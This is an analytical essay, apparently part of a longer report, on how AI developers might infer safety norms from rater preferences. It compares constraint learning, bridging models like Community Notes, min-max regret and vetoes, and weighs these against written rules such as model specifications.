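In robotics, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints from what people avoid. It assumes that a person performs a task safely and comes close to minimizing a known cost function, such as travel time. If a driver takes a slow route, every faster route must break some rule. A single faster route doesn't show which spot on it is forbidden, but the places the driver did go are allowed, and combining many routes narrows down the rest. The method recovers only places that must be forbidden and may miss others. It also needs to know the cost function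 in advance, because otherwise the driver might simply prefer the slow route.

A safety constraint learned from a single task can forbid almost everything. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should never break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A robot that learns only from sandwich-making may conclude that anything the cook didn't do is unsafe. Other tasks correct this because they require different actions under the same constraint. But with 100 situations and 5 possible actions in each, the paper's result for recovering the constraint exactly requires 500 distinct expert strategies, and the constraint must be what stops each of them from earning more reward.

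Both methods assume a common constraint, so they can't test for one. But they suggest which comparisons to collect. If raters reject working instructions for a weapon in a chemistry lesson, a thriller and a history essay, even when the response is otherwise excellent, that is better evidence for a rule than the same number of rejections in one setting.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social media platform X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that appear under posts, other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people on different sides find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original name, gives the model:

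predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

X publishes a note if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40. The algorithm estimates all of these terms from the ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) presents this as a reason to use the method elsewhere.

Suppose a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, and the baseline and leniency add up to 0.2 for everyone. One camp, with a viewpoint of 1, contains 90% of the raters, and all of them rate a note helpful. Everyone in the other camp, with a viewpoint of −1, rates it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but the model gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.3, so X doesn't publish it. If the average rating had been 0.8 in each camp, the note's helpfulness would be 0.6.

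A similar model for safety ratings would be attractive because its leniency term would absorb differences in strictness, which account for much of the disagreement in DICES, and because a large camp couldn't settle a disputed question by outnumbering a small one. But what counts as shared depends partly on the modeller. The model fits the ratings in the example equally well if the large camp's viewpoint is 0.2 and the small camp's is −1.8. The note's helpfulness is then 0.7, and X would publish it. The algorithm selects between the two versions by penalising large values, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a penalty rate five times as high for helpfulness and leniency as for viewpoints. This difference tends to favour the version in which less is shared.

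The helpfulness term is also closer to an average of the two camps' ratings than to the lower rating. Before penalties, a note that one camp rates 1.0 and the other rates 0.2 would just reach the threshold. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a stricter and simpler rule that ranks statements by the lowest rate of agreement in any group, though this requires knowing the groups.

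X's model uses a single dimension of viewpoint, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If 5% of people dissented about harm and were spread evenly across the main divide, they would slightly lower the ratings in both camps and otherwise go unnoticed. When the camps disagree about a note, it stays unpublished. For a chatbot, a developer could block a response only if both camps call it harmful, or allow it only if both call it acceptable. The first rule would allow every disputed response and the second would block every one, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either rule.

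### Average utility, regret and vetoes

Chidambaram and colleagues have a different way to combine groups. Their expectation-maximisation method produces a language model for each class of raters. They then train a single model to minimise the largest regret, where a class's regret is

the average reward from its own best model − the average reward from the combined model.

In simulations based on opinion surveys from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training and 3.54 for picking one of the class models at random. In the simulation with two opposed personalities, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26.

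The rule can protect only groups that the method has found. In the second simulation, the models predicted the opposed groups' choices much less accurately than models trained on the true types, even with three-way choices. A low estimated regret is therefore weak evidence that the rule serves real dissenters well.

Even when the groups are known, the choice of rule matters. The table applies four rules to three populations. The safe response always has a utility of zero. The first population is the 70/30 example, where the risky response has a utility of 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority. In the second, only 5% object. In the third, 97% mildly object, with a utility of −1, and 3% strongly want the risky response, with a utility of 10.

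| Rule | 30% strongly object | 5% strongly object | 3% strongly want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Risky, with 51% of choices | Risky, with 69% | Safe, with 71% |
| Average utility | Safe (risky averages −2.3) | Risky (averages 0.45) | Safe (risky averages −0.67) |
| Min-max regret | Risky 9% of the time | Risky 9% of the time | Risky 91% of the time |
| Veto on the risky response | Safe | Safe | Safe |

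Min-max regret minimizes the larger of the two groups' regrets. In the first population, if the model gives the risky response with probability p, the mild raters' regret is 1 − p and the firm raters' regret is 10p. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/11. The calculation does not use the groups' sizes, so a class of raters who misread the instructions would count as much as everyone else.

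This is a poor rule for serious harm. It breaks a minority's constraint one time in eleven, and in the third population it gives 3% of raters nearly everything they want over the objections of the other 97%. It also depends on the size of each rater's utility, which comparisons hardly reveal. A rater with a utility of −10 and one with −1,000 make almost the same choices, but the second would reduce the share of risky responses from 9% to 0.1%. Asking raters for their utilities directly would give them a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues propose charging raters so that honesty is their best strategy, but this seems hard to arrange for ordinary users.

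Min-max regret is more suitable for style, where an occasional response that someone dislikes does them no serious harm. A veto is better for severe harms because one rater's objection outweighs any number of approvals. But a single misclick could then block a response, so a developer would want to require that some minimum share of raters object consistently, in repeated questions, before a veto takes effect.

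### When the share of dissenters is only bounded

These rules all assume the population is known. Usually the developer knows only a range, such as the 0% to 10% of dissenters compatible with the win rates in populations A and B. A cautious developer can calculate each policy's loss across that range and choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

Suppose the developer is considering a rule about a mildly risky kind of response. One policy applies the rule to everyone. The other relaxes it for any user who picks the less safe response in all three comparisons. In population A, where a fifth of people click at random and nobody dissents, the second policy relaxes the rule for 2.6% of users, all of them by mistake. In population B, it relaxes the rule for 7.0% of users, nearly all of them real dissenters, and misses other dissenters who make up 3.2% of users.

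Holding one dissenter to a rule they reject counts as a loss of 1, and relaxing the rule for somebody who doesn't reject it counts as a loss of L. Applying the rule to everyone gives a loss of zero in A and 0.10 per user in B. Personalising gives a loss per user of 0.026 × L in A and, if L is small, about 0.03 in B. Personalising therefore has the smaller worst-case loss if L is below about 4, and the universal rule does if L is higher. Including the populations between A and B doesn't change this, because the losses vary linearly between them.

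For swearing or dark humour, L might well be below 4. For instructions that could kill people, L is surely far above 4, and even then the calculation favours personalising too much. It assumes that relaxing the rule for a real dissenter does no harm, but someone else may be hurt. The errors are also not equally reversible, because a developer can drop an unpopular rule next month but can't take back a working recipe for a weapon.

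Anonymous choices put no limit on how strongly dissenters feel, so the worst-case loss from applying the rule to everyone is unlimited unless the developer caps how much any one person's loss can count. Choosing that cap is a moral judgement. It may be easier to collect data that narrows the limits, for example by having each rater judge more than one pair.

### Inferring norms or writing them down

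Even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences wouldn't settle whether those preferences should bind anyone else. Suppose every rater prefers a confident answer about combining two medicines, and the answer is dangerously wrong. The raters really do agree, but they know too little for their agreement to justify anything. Experts in DICES were often stricter than the majority, so such gaps between raters and experts may not be rare.

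A rule can also be justified without agreement. A chatbot shouldn't give out a private person's home address, even if most raters like the responses that do. Many safety norms protect people who, like the person at that address, never see the responses, so their preferences aren't in the data.

Even so, there are good reasons to learn norms from choices. Kim and colleagues argue that people easily forget to state constraints that any human helper would understand, and Chou and colleagues call it impractical to program every constraint into a robot. Raters can apply standards they couldn't put into words. Choices also show how people trade one value against another, whereas strict and lenient readers can interpret a written rule against "harmful" content differently. And if the rules come only from a company's employees, other people may not share them.

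The case for writing norms down seems stronger for severe harms. OpenAI has written norms down in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. People outside the company can read such a document and object to it, which they can't easily do with a reward model's parameters. A written rule can cover dangers that hardly ever appear in preference data, and random clicking doesn't weaken it. It can also state a hard constraint exactly, while choices give only a lower bound on the constraint's weight.

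Asking the public for input partly addresses the worry about who writes the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants judged explicit rules, so what they were agreeing to was clearer than when a rater picks one response over another. But somebody still has to decide whom to invite and how to count the votes, and a principle that nearly everyone supports may be too vague to settle a hard case.

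Developers can use raters' choices to check written rules. For a rule against weapon instructions, they could show raters some pairs in which the response that breaks the rule is much more useful, and others in which a harmless response mentions weapons. If raters keep preferring the harmless response that the rule would block, the rule is probably worded too broadly. If a consistent minority prefers the working instructions, the norm isn't universal, but the developer may still have good reason to keep the rule.
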